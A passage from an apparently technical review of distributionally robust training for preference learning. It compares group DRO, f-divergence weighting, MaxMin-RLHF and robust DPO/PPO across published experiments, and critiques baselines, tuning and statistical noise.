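When $a_A$ is above one half and $a_B$ is below it, group B has the higher loss at any positive margin, and its loss rises as the margin grows. At any negative margin, group A has the higher loss, which rises as the margin falls. The worst-case loss is therefore lowest at a margin of zero. This result doesn't depend on group size, so a group that supplies 1% of the data would have the same effect as one that supplies 20%.

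If both groups lean toward the same response, group DRO predicts the preference rate of the group closer to 0.5. With rates of 0.9 and 0.6, it predicts 0.6. This is reasonable when the 0.6 reflects real ambivalence, but carelessness can produce the same rate and therefore the same loss. Labelers who click at random have a rate of 0.5 and a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. Group DRO would treat them as the worst-off group and move the prediction for everyone to 0.5, which would not benefit the random clickers.

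Group DRO sets one weight per group for all the prompts in a dataset. If the groups judged the same prompts, a flexible enough model will predict, on each prompt, the average of the groups' rates under those weights. That average can be far from 0.5 on any particular prompt, so one dissenting group doesn't force every prediction to an even split. But the weights still depend on the losses, not on group size.

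A DPO model with a margin of zero is indifferent between the two responses, but it keeps the reference policy's odds between them, including any bias toward one. If the reference policy was ten times more likely to write response 1, the trained model is too, and group B is no better off than before preference training.

The last row of the table is better for both groups than any other row. A model with access to the group can give each group its own answer, so there is no longer a trade-off between them. Minimizing the average loss then also minimizes the worst group's loss, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM already solves the group DRO problem. The robust loss can help only when data, model capacity or training time is limited.

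### Groups that are rare or hard

In Sagawa and colleagues' image and text classification experiments, each input has one right answer, so there is no conflict of this sort. The danger is that the model learns a shortcut that works for most of the data. In Waterbirds, a dataset they built by pasting birds onto backgrounds, the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a strong but unreliable hint of contradiction. The group labels are available during training but not at test time.

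With standard settings, both ERM and group DRO fit the training data almost perfectly, and group DRO mostly has nothing left to reweight. This is the convergence to ERM that Zhai and colleagues later explained. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the perfect fit, either with a penalty on large parameters up to 10,000 times the usual strength or by stopping training early. They also ran a wider search in which each method could use its best settings. The table gives accuracy on the worst test group, in percent:

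| Dataset | Standard, ERM / DRO | Strong penalty, ERM / DRO | Early stopping, ERM / DRO | Wider search, ERM / DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 | 63.7 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 47.8 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | – | 66.0 / 77.7 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

The largest gaps, such as 6.7% against 86.0%, arise partly because ERM got worse. A model that minimizes average loss and can't fit every example will fit the rare group poorly. The wider search is the fairer comparison, and there group DRO still leads in worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

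An adjustment for overfitting accounts for part of group DRO's result in the wider search. Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss, so Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a tuned constant. In the strong-penalty setting on Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

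Sampling every group equally often can achieve much of the gain without an adversary. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, though, it reached only 64.8%, below ERM, apparently because training overemphasized the rare group at the others' expense. Equal sampling corrects for a group's size, whereas group DRO responds to its loss, and a small group may be easy. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights means solving the group DRO problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

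Two years later, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, ran a larger comparison. They gave each method 50 random combinations of settings, repeated each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Besides equal sampling, they tried throwing data away until every group was as small as the smallest. They also added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which the task is to detect toxicity. These are their worst-group accuracies:

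| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data to equalize groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The differences between the three methods that use group labels in training are within the error bars except on MultiNLI, where group DRO leads by more than 8 points. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because the negation shortcut applies to only a small part of that dataset (about 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words). Discarding data worked surprisingly well. On Waterbirds it leaves only 224 images, 56 in each of four groups, yet a model pretrained on a large image collection reached 89.1% with them. Training was also about seven times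 faster than with group DRO.

ERM's worst-group accuracy changed even more. On CelebA it was 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' wider search and 79.7% here. On Waterbirds it rose from 63.7% to 85.5%. Much of group DRO's original lead probably came from comparing it with a poorly tuned ERM baseline.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also tested where group labels matter. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 for ERM. Training without group labels reduced it much less. The best method that did so, which balanced the classes instead, averaged 76.2%, 4.3 points below group DRO. A developer who can label only a few thousand comparisons by group should therefore label the validation set first.

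### Group-robust preference optimization

Ramesh and colleagues apply group DRO to preference training without a separate reward model. They call their method group-robust preference optimization (GRPO). The abbreviation more often refers to group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm in which the "group" is a batch of responses to one prompt.

The objective is the largest DPO loss over the groups. The update is close to Sagawa and colleagues', with one change in the sampling. The algorithm draws comparisons in proportion to group size, so small groups come up less often, and it compensates by multiplying both the loss in the weight update and the gradient by $N/N_g$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group. For a group with 20% of the data, this factor is 5. Besides the DPO version, GR-DPO, there is GR-IPO, based on identity preference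 optimization (IPO). IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left( h - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the DPO margin divided by $\beta$. The squared loss has a finite target, so minimizing it does not drive $h$ to infinity when every label on a pair agrees.

Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can give different answers to groups that disagree, and the 0.5 in the two-group example doesn't arise. They also prove that making KL-penalized reward maximization robust across groups has no effect in this setup. Because each group has its own prompts, the policy can find the best responses for each group separately, and the ordinary solution is already the best one for the worst-off group.

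Unequal learning remains, and Ramesh and colleagues vary its two causes in synthetic experiments. Each run uses a linear model and 300 comparisons from two groups. The groups may differ in size, with 80% of the comparisons in one and 20% in the other. They may also differ in difficulty, with one group comparing each action with the most distant alternative, which makes the better one easy to spot, and the other comparing it with the closest. Ramesh and colleagues average over 20 random seeds and include a baseline, which they call importance sampling, that weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. They measure the worst group's validation loss and its reward error, which is the true reward lost by taking the action the model scores highest.

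| Difference between groups | Main design | Variant in which groups share features |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | Robust versions slightly ahead of inverse-size weighting | GR-DPO slightly ahead, GR-IPO level |
| Difficulty only | Robust versions ahead of ordinary training | GR-DPO ahead; GR-IPO has lower loss but higher reward error than IPO |
| Both | Robust versions clearly ahead of both baselines | GR-DPO ahead; GR-IPO has lower loss but higher reward error than both IPO baselines |

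This is the pattern one would expect from MultiNLI. Inverse-size weighting accounts for nearly all the improvement when groups differ only in size, but it can't help when equally large groups differ in difficulty, because it gives them equal weights. The GR-IPO results in the last column also show that a lower worst-group loss doesn't guarantee better decisions for that group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute these results to overfitting.

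The test on real opinions uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. It covers five countries: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt asks for the opinion of people in the named country. The preferred response is that country's most popular answer, and the rejected response is a random other answer. The test runs GR-IPO and ordinary IPO on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with five seeds each.

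GR-IPO had the lower loss and the higher accuracy on the worst-off country, and it narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst countries. The paper shows these results only in plots, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state. Each country's test set is a tenth of its data, between 31 and 71 questions, so a single question changes a country's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points.

The only baseline was ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues ran inverse-size weighting on the synthetic data but not here, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the adversary from that of balancing. Balancing might not have been enough, because the two worst-off groups were the second and the fifth, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries. Both have more data than India and China, and inverse-size weighting would have reduced Japan's influence.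 The methods also differed in that the IPO runs lowered their learning rate when the *average* validation loss stopped improving, while the GR-IPO runs did so when the *worst group's* loss stopped improving. Given Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' results on model selection, some of the gain could plausibly come from that choice. An ordinary IPO run tuned on the worst country's loss would have shown whether it did.

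The labels also hide how much people within a country disagree. When a question has two possible answers, a 51 to 49 split among Nigerians produces the same kind of comparison as a 95 to 5 split. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) addresses this by conditioning the model on people's stated beliefs, so it learns the spread of opinions within a group. Jian and Yang make the related criticism that group DRO assumes each group's data stay the same and only the groups' proportions change.

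Ramesh and colleagues say themselves that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard. They also offer a compromise for developers who find the pure worst case too conservative:

$$(1-\chi) \sum_{g} \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

The fixed weights $\mu_g$ can be equal across groups or match each group's share of the data. As $\chi$ rose from 0 to 1 in the synthetic tests, the worst group's loss fell and the average loss rose. Small changes in $\chi$ can have large effects when groups disagree and the model can't distinguish them. In the two-group example, with $\mu_g$ equal to the data shares, $\chi = 0.2$ moves the prediction from 0.76 to 0.65, and any value above about 0.46 gives full indifference.

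### A reward model for each group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) keep the two stages of RLHF but optimize the policy for the worst-off group in the second. They start from the ERM problem in the example above, where a single reward model fitted to mixed data learns the weighted average of the groups' preferences. They prove a lower bound on how far a policy trained on that model falls short for a group, and the bound grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

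The method trains a separate reward model for each group. It does not need group labels, only a record of who made each comparison. It assigns each labeler to the reward model that best predicts that labeler's choices, retrains each model on its labelers' data, and repeats. In tests with 60 simulated labelers from two groups, this sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Policy training then alternates between finding the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest expected score and updating the policy to raise that score.

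The worst case applies to the responses the policy writes, so the outcome can be better than indifference. In a small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated labelers wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short, which suits both groups. Such a compromise is impossible when the choice is between two fixed responses, or when one group wants exactly what the other objects to.

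The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 playing the labelers. As the majority outnumbered the minority by more, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70.4% at 1:1 to 48.8% at 2:1 and 42.0% at 10:1. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the original model's on 50 instructions. The table gives the win rate for the worse-off of the two groups, in percent, for three pairs of groups:

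| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, 10:1 data | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.0 |
| Single reward model, 1:1 data | 52.0 | 53.7 | 52.6 |
| Max-min over two reward models | 57.5 | 54.5 | 55.6 |

Balancing the data achieves 55% of the max-min method's gain on the first pair, 91% on the second and 72% on the third. The max-min policy still leads by 0.8 to 5.5 points, but this is less than the standard error of about 7 points for a win rate over 50 instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against training one reward model on imbalanced data, but weak evidence for the max-min step.

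The method also depends on comparing scores across the groups' reward models, but preference comparisons between responses don't put those scores on a common scale. Adding 10 to every score from one group's model would leave its predicted preferences unchanged but could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. Users should therefore make the scores comparable first, for instance by measuring each group's improvement over the reference policy.

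*MPO* (2025) relates the max-min objective to multi-objective RLHF, which maximizes a weighted sum of several rewards. The max-min objective amounts to letting an adversary choose the weights. *MPO* finds that both approaches have practical limitations and proposes a post-processing method instead.

### Comparing each group with its own best

The group DRO objective depends only on the highest group loss. If one group's preferences are so noisy that its loss must stay high, the other groups' losses can rise to that level without making the objective worse. In the two-group example with a model that knows the group, group B's loss can't go below 0.50. Once it reaches 0.50, the objective is the same whether group A's loss is 0.33 or 0.49.

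Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, replace the single worst case with a separate benchmark for each group. The benchmark is the average satisfaction the group's members would get from the best single policy that treats them all alike. Dividing it by their average satisfaction with the learned policy gives a ratio called distortion, which is 1 when the learned policy matches the benchmark. Their algorithm bounds the distortion of every group at once, including groups that overlap, such as women and people over 60. A developer can't train a separate policy for each of these groups, because a woman of 70 belongs to both but can receive only one response. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share.

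The policy needs information about which groups a user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate how much this information can matter with two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses. Each user gets a value of 1 from the preferred response and 0 from the other. A policy that treats everyone the same has an average value of one half, however the developer trains it, while a policy that is given the user's type can average 1 by choosing the response that type prefers.

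In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, their method had an average worst-group distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, the best-known method for learning one policy for the whole population. Only their method's policy had access to group information, so the gap reflects the value of knowing the user's group at least as much as the value of the new algorithm. A closer test of the algorithm would give ordinary training the same group information.

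## Reweighting hard examples when groups are unknown

Many preference datasets don't record who made each comparison or what it was about, so they lack the group labels that group DRO needs. f-divergence DRO doesn't need them, because its adversary reweights individual comparisons by their loss. Suppose 5% of the comparisons come from speakers of a dialect that nobody tagged. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the uncertainty set includes a deployment where those speakers supply 15% of the comparisons. It also includes one where mislabeled comparisons grow from 5% to 15%, and the adversary picks the distribution in the set with the highest average loss.

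### How the adversary sets the weights

For $n$ comparisons with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, ERM gives each a weight of $1/n$. The adversary picks new weights $q_i$, non-negative and summing to one, that maximize $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ within the radius.

Under total variation, moving a small amount $\delta$ of weight from comparison $j$ to comparison $i$ changes the average loss by $\delta(\ell_i - \ell_j)$, so the best move is always from the lowest loss to the highest. The adversary empties the easiest comparison, then the next easiest, and so on until it has moved $\rho$ in total, and all of it goes to the single hardest comparison. The result is

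$$\max_q \sum_i q_i \ell_i = \rho\, \ell_{\max} + (1-\rho)\, \mathrm{CVaR}$$

where CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is here the average loss over the worst $1-\rho$ share of the data. Kuhn and colleagues prove a more general version in which the adversary can put the moved weight on any possible example, even one missing from the dataset. Training algorithms restrict it to the data.

For KL divergence, the limit is $\sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) \le \rho$. Let $\gamma$ be the multiplier on this limit and $\mu$ the multiplier that keeps the sum at one. At the maximum,

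$$\ell_i - \gamma\left(\log(n q_i) + 1\right) - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\gamma}}$$

These are the exponential weights behind the steeper loss in Hu and colleagues' analysis, and they are positive for every comparison. For a given radius $\rho$, the temperature $\gamma$ is the value that minimizes $\gamma \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\gamma}\right) + \gamma\rho$, and the minimum is the worst-case loss.

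For chi-squared, the limit is $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (n q_i - 1)^2 \le \rho$. (Some papers, and the error-rate example earlier, leave out the ½, which doubles the radius for the same set.) Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, find the weights with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The changes in weight sum to zero, so the extra loss is $\sum_i (q_i - \frac{1}{n})(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss. For a fixed total change, this is largest when each change in weight is proportional to that comparison's distance from the mean:

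$$q_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The formula holds as long as it gives no negative weights.

A batch of four comparisons with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 shows the difference:

| Method | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.3 | Weight on 1.4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
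| Total variation, ρ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.825 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| KL, temperature 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Total variation, ρ ≥ 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.40 |

The KL row looks harsh because a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.63 on this batch. Radii for different divergences are on different scales, so setting $\rho = 0.2$ for both a KL method and a total variation method doesn't make them comparable.

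### What a small radius penalizes

Putting the chi-squared weights back into the average loss gives

$$\max_q \sum_i q_i \ell_i = \bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho}\; s$$

Robust training therefore minimizes the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. In the example, this formula is exact up to a radius of about 0.86, where its weight on the easiest comparison reaches zero. With KL divergence, the leading term is the same at small radii. Even at the fairly large KL radius of 0.63, the approximation gives 1.09, against a true value of 1.14.

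The expansion shows when a robust loss can rank models differently from ERM. If two models have the same mean loss, the robust loss is lower for the one whose losses vary less. Under the 0-1 loss, the error rate determines the standard deviation, so the penalty adds no information, as expected from Hu and colleagues' theorem.

Duchi and Namkoong designed the penalty to account for sampling error. Their radius is $\rho/n$, which shrinks as the dataset grows. With $\rho = 3$ and 400,000 comparisons, it would be 0.0000075, far below the radii of 0.1 or more that people use against distribution shift. In their experiments, the robust method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. They show that when the model is correctly specified, the robust method adds a bias that ERM doesn't have.

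Total variation behaves differently. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that its small-radius penalty is $\rho(\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min})$, the gap between the largest and smallest losses. In the four-loss batch, that is 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325, which accounts for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.825. The standard deviation depends on every comparison, whereas this gap depends on just two. If the comparison at 1.4 is a labeling mistake, the total variation adversary gives all the weight it can move to that mistake. (Methods for noisy labels often do the reverse and give high-loss pairs less weight.)

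### Setting the weights one batch at a time

On a full dataset, total variation would be almost unusable because, at $\rho = 0.2$, a single comparison out of 400,000 would receive 20% of the total weight. In practice, developers compute the weights within each small batch. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) shows that the average worst case over random batches is never higher than the worst case over the full data, because a small batch often misses the hardest examples. For CVaR and chi-squared, the paper proves that this gap shrinks toward zero as the batch grows. In its tests with linear image classifiers, the gap was already negligible at batches of 10.

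Mandal and colleagues build on this method and state a similar bound for total variation, with a gap of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ for batches of size $n$. But a bound that depends only on the batch size can't hold for every dataset. Suppose one comparison in 400,000 has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At $\rho = 0.2$, the worst case over the full data is 0.2. A batch of 10,000 contains the bad comparison only 2.5% of the time, so the average worst case over batches is about 0.005. The batch method therefore optimizes a milder objective than the one in the formula, which is probably preferable. The same radius can also produce different objectives at different batch sizes.

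At $\rho = 1$, the largest possible total variation distance, the adversary can move all the weight, so each training step uses only the comparison with the highest loss under the current model in its batch. A batch of $n$ already reaches this point at $\rho = 1 - 1/n$. For a batch of 16, that is about 0.94, and training discards the other 15 comparisons.

### Reward models trained on the worst comparisons

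Mandal and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments with this method, presented at ICML 2026. They used 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, which combines several public preference datasets, and trained for two epochs with low-rank adapters and a batch size of 16 comparisons per GPU. They took the training settings from earlier work and did not tune them for either loss. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2B, with standard errors over five runs. The second column gives the weight on the hardest comparison in a batch of 16 under total variation.

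| Training | Weight on hardest | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 6% | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 16% | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 26% | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 46% | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
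| ρ = 0.6 | 66% | 82.3 ± 4.1 | 33.6 ± 4.2 | 58.2 ± 5.6 | 50.5 ± 5.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 86% | 75.4 ± 6.9 | 37.3 ± 4.0 | 56.5 ± 5.7 | 47.4 ± 7.7 | 54.1 ± 5.3 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 100% | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

At $\rho = 0.2$, the best radius, the average score rises by about one standard error of the difference, and the reasoning score rises by 1.9 standard errors. The hard chat score falls by 3.5 standard errors, so this loss is better established than either gain. The safety score doesn't change. Beyond $\rho = 0.2$ the models perform much worse, and at $\rho = 1$ the average is no better than guessing.

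Mandal and colleagues also break the reasoning score down into one math subset and six coding subsets, but for a single run at each radius. RewardBench gives the math subset half the weight in the reasoning score, so one can reconstruct that run's score and set it beside the five-run average:

| Training | Reasoning, five runs | Reasoning, single run | Math subset, single run | Mean of coding subsets, single run |
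|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.8 | 65.3 | 47.7 | 82.8 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 68.9 | 68.4 | 55.5 | 81.3 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 61.7 | 83.9 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 52.1 | 76.6 | 71.1 | 82.1 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 55.3 | 82.7 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 47.4 | 74.4 | 66.2 | 82.5 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 44.7 | 76.4 | 70.9 | 81.8 |

The single runs show good accuracy at the same radii where average accuracy drops sharply. Someone with only these runs would choose $\rho = 0.4$, which lowers reasoning accuracy by 15 points on average. If the single run at $\rho = 1$ was one of the five, the other four averaged about 37%. Mandal and colleagues highlight gains of 23.4, 3.1, 2.4 and 5.5 points on four of the subsets, but each gain is measured at the best radius for that subset (0.4, 0.6 or 0.8).

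Nearly all of the single-run improvement at $\rho = 0.2$ is on the math subset, which rises by 14 points while the coding mean rises by 1. ERM scores 47.7% on math, which is close to chance, so any change had a lot of room to help. Mandal and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance why DRO should improve reasoning.

### A second model, a second divergence and other test sets

The appendix reports the same experiment on Mistral-7B, a larger open model, with one run per radius. ERM has the highest average, at 79.3%, compared with 77.6% at $\rho = 0.1$, 78.8% at 0.2 and 69.1% at 0.4. Accuracy on the math subset varies erratically, from 51.0% with ERM to 39.8% at $\rho = 0.1$ and 57.9% at 0.2. Accuracy on hard chat falls again, from 61.4% to 59.4% and then 56.1%, and this decline is the most consistent effect of the robust loss across the two models.

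Chi-squared weights gave similar results on Gemma-2B, again in single runs. For these runs, Mandal and colleagues excluded the training data that came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The RewardBench average was 73.0% for ERM, 74.1% at $\rho = 0.05$, 73.4% at 0.1 and 74.5% at 0.2. It then dropped to 67.5% at 0.3 and 56.5% at 0.4.

The appendix reports two ERM baselines on this filtered data, one for the total variation runs and one for the chi-squared runs, and the gaps between them give a rough idea of the noise. They scored 73.6% and 73.0% on RewardBench, and 74.3% and 75.5% on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback. On two test sets from outside the training data, they scored 78.2% and 79.6% (HHH Alignment) and 75.8% and 73.6% (MT-Bench). Most of the differences between robust and ordinary reward models at small radii are no bigger than these gaps.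 On the unfiltered data, for example, the robust model with $\rho = 0.1$ scored 0.4 points above ERM on Unified-Feedback, the same as ERM on HHH Alignment, and 0.9 points above it on MT-Bench.

### Why accuracy collapses

A rough calculation suggests why the drops begin where they do. The ordinary reward model agrees with about 76.5% of held-out labels from its own training distribution and disagrees with the other 23.5%. Suppose the disagreement is unpredictable and spread evenly over the data. An adversary that moves $\rho$ of the weight onto the disagreeing labels raises their share to $0.235 + \rho$. Once their share reaches one half, at $\rho \approx 0.27$, the best robust margin is zero, as in the earlier example with a 70% majority. The same calculation for chi-squared, with 75.5% agreement, gives a radius of about 0.18. The observed drops came between 0.2 and 0.4 for total variation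 and between 0.2 and 0.3 for chi-squared.

Real comparisons differ in difficulty, so the threshold isn't sharp. In one series of single runs on the data without HH-RLHF, training with total variation scored within 2 points of ERM on RewardBench up to $\rho = 0.8$. But the calculation is still a quick check to make before training. If labels disagree with a good ordinary model a quarter of the time, a total variation radius above 0.25 leaves little to learn.

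The damage was also worse on RewardBench than on familiar data. At a chi-squared radius of 0.4, accuracy on Unified-Feedback fell by 1.9 points (75.5% to 73.6%), while the RewardBench average fell by 16.5. With total variation at $\rho = 0.6$, in runs that left out comparisons from Chatbot Arena, they fell by 5.1 and 20.7 points respectively. Very small margins may be enough to rank familiar responses correctly but be outweighed by the model's errors on unfamiliar ones. A developer who checked only held-out training data would have missed most of the harm, which occurred on the kind of data where the robust loss was supposed to help.

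### Policies trained with robust PPO

For the second stage of RLHF, Mandal and colleagues modified proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Their adversary gives more weight to prompts on which the policy's reward is low after the KL penalty. They trained on 5,000 examples and used the same radius for the reward model and the policy.

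There are reasons to expect little from this step. Ramesh and colleagues' argument about separate prompts applies here too, so a flexible enough policy has the same optimum no matter how the adversary weights the prompts. The adversary also compares rewards across prompts, but preference data don't put those rewards on a common scale. Comparing scores across groups in MaxMin-RLHF has the same problem.

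On Gemma-2B, MT-Bench scores improved only at $\rho = 0.1$, the setting described in the first section. At every larger radius, the policy scored between 59.4 and 59.6, just below the ordinary policy's 59.9. HHH Alignment scores showed no trend as the radius grew. Ordinary PPO scored 66.9, and the robust policies scored 68.1, 66.2, 67.1, 67.9, 66.7 and 66.4, in order of increasing radius. A single run again overstated the MT-Bench gain at $\rho = 0.1$, giving 4.9 points where the repeated runs gave 1.7.

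RewardBench can also test a policy. Mandal and colleagues count a comparison as correct if the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, which is the ranking accuracy of Chen and colleagues. In a single run at $\rho = 0.1$, the reasoning score rose from 45.9% to 55.9%. All of the gain came from the math subset, which rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, while all six coding subsets got worse. The probability of a whole response tends to fall with its length, so the initial math score may be far below chance because the policy favored shorter solutions. If so, a change in that preference would affect the score even if mathematical ability stayed the same.

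On MT-Bench with Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO scored 31.3 and robust PPO at $\rho = 0.1$ scored 57.8, but the ordinary PPO run had evidently failed. Ordinary PPO scored 59.8 on the much smaller Gemma model, and ordinary DPO scored 67.7 on Mistral. The robust runs at $\rho = 0.6$ and 1.0 evidently failed too, scoring 28.1 and 32.9. The comparison provides little evidence about robustness to shift until someone finds settings at which ordinary PPO works on this model.

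### Robust DPO and the gain without a shift

Mandal and colleagues got their most consistent improvements with DPO, training on the full 400,000 comparisons for one epoch. They report standard errors for Gemma-2B (0.2 or less at the smaller radii and up to 2.6 at the larger ones) but not for Mistral-7B.

| Training | Gemma: Unified-Feedback | Gemma: HHH | Gemma: MT-Bench | Mistral: Unified-Feedback | Mistral: HHH | Mistral: MT-Bench |
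|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 72.2 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

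On Mistral, every radius from 0.1 to 0.8 beats ordinary DPO on all three test sets, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gain on Unified-Feedback is puzzling because those test comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data, so there is no shift to protect against and ordinary DPO already minimizes the right average. Gotoh and colleagues note that a robust solution can beat the ordinary one on new data from the same distribution, but that this is not guaranteed and any advantage is likely to be small. On Gemma, however, the advantage reaches 3.6 points.

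The most likely explanation is that ordinary DPO hadn't finished learning. It was trained for one epoch, at a learning rate that Mandal and colleagues had chosen for PPO. As with Zhao and Thrampoulidis's rare digits, extra weight makes the model learn the hard pairs sooner, which can raise accuracy on any test set after one epoch. The robust weights also make the average update larger, somewhat like a higher learning rate, although the Adam-type optimizer cancels much of that effect. If this explanation is right, ordinary DPO with a higher learning rate, a second epoch or a different $\beta$ should close much of the gap on Unified-Feedback. If it closed the gap there but not on HHH Alignment and MT-Bench, the remaining gap would be better evidence that the robust weights protect against distribution shift.

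The last row is also hard to reconcile with protection against shift. On Gemma, $\rho = 1$ scores highest on familiar data but lowest on HHH Alignment, almost 5 points below ordinary DPO. Strikingly, though, DPO does not collapse at a radius where the reward models do. One possible reason is that a DPO policy starts as a competent language model, while a reward model's scoring layer must be learned from scratch.

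Mandal and colleagues also tested DPO policies on RewardBench after training on 20,000 comparisons. The average score was 50.3% for ordinary DPO, between 49.0% and 52.0% for radii $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.8, and 57.0% at $\rho = 1$. The math subset rose from 13.2% to 52.1%, which accounts for 4.9 of the 6.7 points gained in the average.

### Smaller radii and parts of responses

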